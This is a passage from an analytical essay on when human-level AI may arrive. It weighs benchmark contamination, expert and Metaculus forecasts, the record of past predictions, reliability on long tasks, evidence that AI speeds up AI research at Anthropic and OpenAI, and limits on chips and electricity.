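In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith object that the scores are largely a product of the tests. Companies train language models on text from the web, which includes many published test questions and their answers. A model that has seen the answers can score well without being able to solve a new problem.

Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best systems scored around 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. Its staff found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When SWE-bench Pro, which used unpublished code, was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of this gap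 exists because the new problems were longer and harder.

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith also cite this as evidence against the benchmark. But tests that reject correct solutions make a model look worse than it is, so they don't support the claim that the scores are inflated.

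Critics are right to suspect contamination in many older tests, but it can't explain all the progress, because models have also improved on problems they are unlikely to have seen. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for official ARC-AGI-3 scores. Developers could still train models on similar public games, but a model that learned to work out unfamiliar rules that way would have learned a general skill. Training data also can't contain the answer to an unsolved problem, and Zvi reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Anthropic says the model can control robots on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9% on a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The company chose to advertise these results, so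 they show what the model can do at its best, not how often it succeeds.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on tests that use new material, resist optimisation and change continually. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence against this prediction, at least for closed puzzles. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that flawed tests aren't evidence that machines lack the abilities being tested, so benchmark contamination doesn't support their claim that human-level AI is impossible.

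### What forecasters expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked people who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will surpass human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of its 2023 survey. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

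The wording may have led respondents to imagine different things. Before the question about all occupations, they considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, which may have brought to mind difficulties that the word "task" doesn't. Whatever the reason, the survey supports a claim such as "experts expect human-level AI in 2047" only if the claim includes the wording of the question.

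The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in spring 2026. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date for that agreement, assuming it happens, was 2050. Someone who held both views would give about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4).

Anyone can submit and update predictions on the forecasting website Metaculus. Two of its questions are about when a single system will pass a fixed list of tests. The table compares these forecasts.

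| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
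| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a Turing test, two academic tests and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI passes a harder Turing test, knowledge and programming tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |

These definitions all differ from the average-person standard. The first four require much more, so people who gave those dates could expect human-level AI earlier without contradicting themselves. The Metaculus lists may be easier to satisfy, because a system could pass every test on them and still fail at something an average person can do. AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, but respondents had answered 21 months earlier, without knowing about the systems released since then.

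The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects faster progress than most. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over programming at a leading company in 2027 and then rapidly improves itself. The group later revised its model and now forecasts full automation of coding about three years later than before. Its forecasts rely heavily on METR's time horizons, so any weakness in those measurements affects its dates. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group has called the time horizons the best benchmark for projecting ahead to very capable AI.

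### The record of earlier predictions

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Chalmers lists several later predictions. The statistician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that a singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, would come by 2021. The novelist Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030.

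Simon, Good and Yudkowsky were wrong, though Yudkowsky had withdrawn his prediction long before 2021. The deadlines Vinge and Kurzweil set are still a few years away. Chalmers was listing people who thought a singularity was coming, so his list is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general. Chalmers himself wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, so he will have been too cautious if it arrives before 2040.

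In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected a larger sample of 95 predictions. More than a third placed human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the prediction, whatever year it was made. Predictions in that range are near enough to be interesting but can't be checked for years. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that an error in the analysis had produced the pair's other, often repeated finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

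In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for AI that can do every task has shrunk rather than stayed constant. It was 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and about 18 in December 2024, a fall of about 27 years over eight years. This doesn't show that the latest date is right, but the researchers have clearly been changing their minds because of what they saw, mostly towards earlier dates.

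Forecasters who follow the field closely have recently been too cautious as well. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimated a factor of about 2 for one company.

### Reliability on long jobs

Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they disagree about how well success on tests carries over to real work. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability, or the ability to notice and fix mistakes, can therefore turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

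OpenAI has published figures on how its own researchers use AI. Its systems now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The company warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to the AI.

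Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same kind of data. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly six to nine hours. Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the projections three or four times as long as Naam's estimates. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections imply.

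OpenAI's systems fail at a fifth of 16-minute tasks but complete nearly half of those that take a few hours, so length can't be the main difficulty. The kind of work matters a great deal. The systems succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Optimists can point to long jobs that went well, such as an operating system that Fable 5.2 designed at an Anthropic engineer's request by coordinating more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days. The operating system starts up on a laptop, but we can't tell from one success how often such projects fail.

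### Whether AI speeds up AI research

If AI makes AI research faster, forecasts based on past rates of progress will give dates that are too late. Suppose human-level AI is 20 years away at the old pace. At twice that pace, it would take 10 years. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, it would take about three years.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff had access to the company's internal data for eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result, that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause.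 It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would help others go faster. The index also covers work that is easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work.

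Evidence from other companies suggests a smaller effect. When METR included every developer's models, the speed-up was a factor of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14. Naam says much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding doesn't rule that out, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without making its training runs grow faster.

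Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the guess were accurate for some of their work, the company's overall speed-up could be much smaller. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest goes no faster, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time, the overall speed-up would be only 2.2 times. How much research can speed up therefore depends mainly on the parts that AI can't yet do.

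Choosing what to investigate seems to be one of them. OpenAI's researchers said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people, though one credited an AI system with important suggestions. But in a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months to keep the best AI tools. One researcher said he was better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

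AI companies take the possibility of AI self-improvement seriously in their safety rules. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released with that rating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi thinks a naive projection puts fully self-directed improvement less than a year away. That would require the work humans still do to be automated as quickly as programming was. METR's results on judgment are the best current reason to doubt that this will happen.

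### Chips, electricity and money

Even if AI speeds up research, experiments still need computers, electricity and money. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion. Prices are still falling. OpenAI charges 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for its predecessor, and says the new model does better on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost per task.

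Over a longer period the limits are harder to avoid. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that power supplies would probably allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That is 400 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, an increase that would take a little under four years at fivefold annual growth. If such a run needed 5 gigawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors, and the demand doubled every year after 2030, the largest run in 2040 would need about 5,000 gigawatts. That is more than all the world's power stations now produce on average.

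If present methods are enough, rapid growth in computing over the next few years makes an early date more likely. If they aren't, that growth will slow before anyone builds human-level AI, and progress will depend more on new ideas, whose timing nobody knows how to predict. A reasonable forecast may therefore give human-level AI a substantial chance of arriving in the next five or ten years and still leave a good deal of probability for the second half of the century.

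People may also decide to develop AI more slowly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR, which was inside Anthropic at the time, found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.
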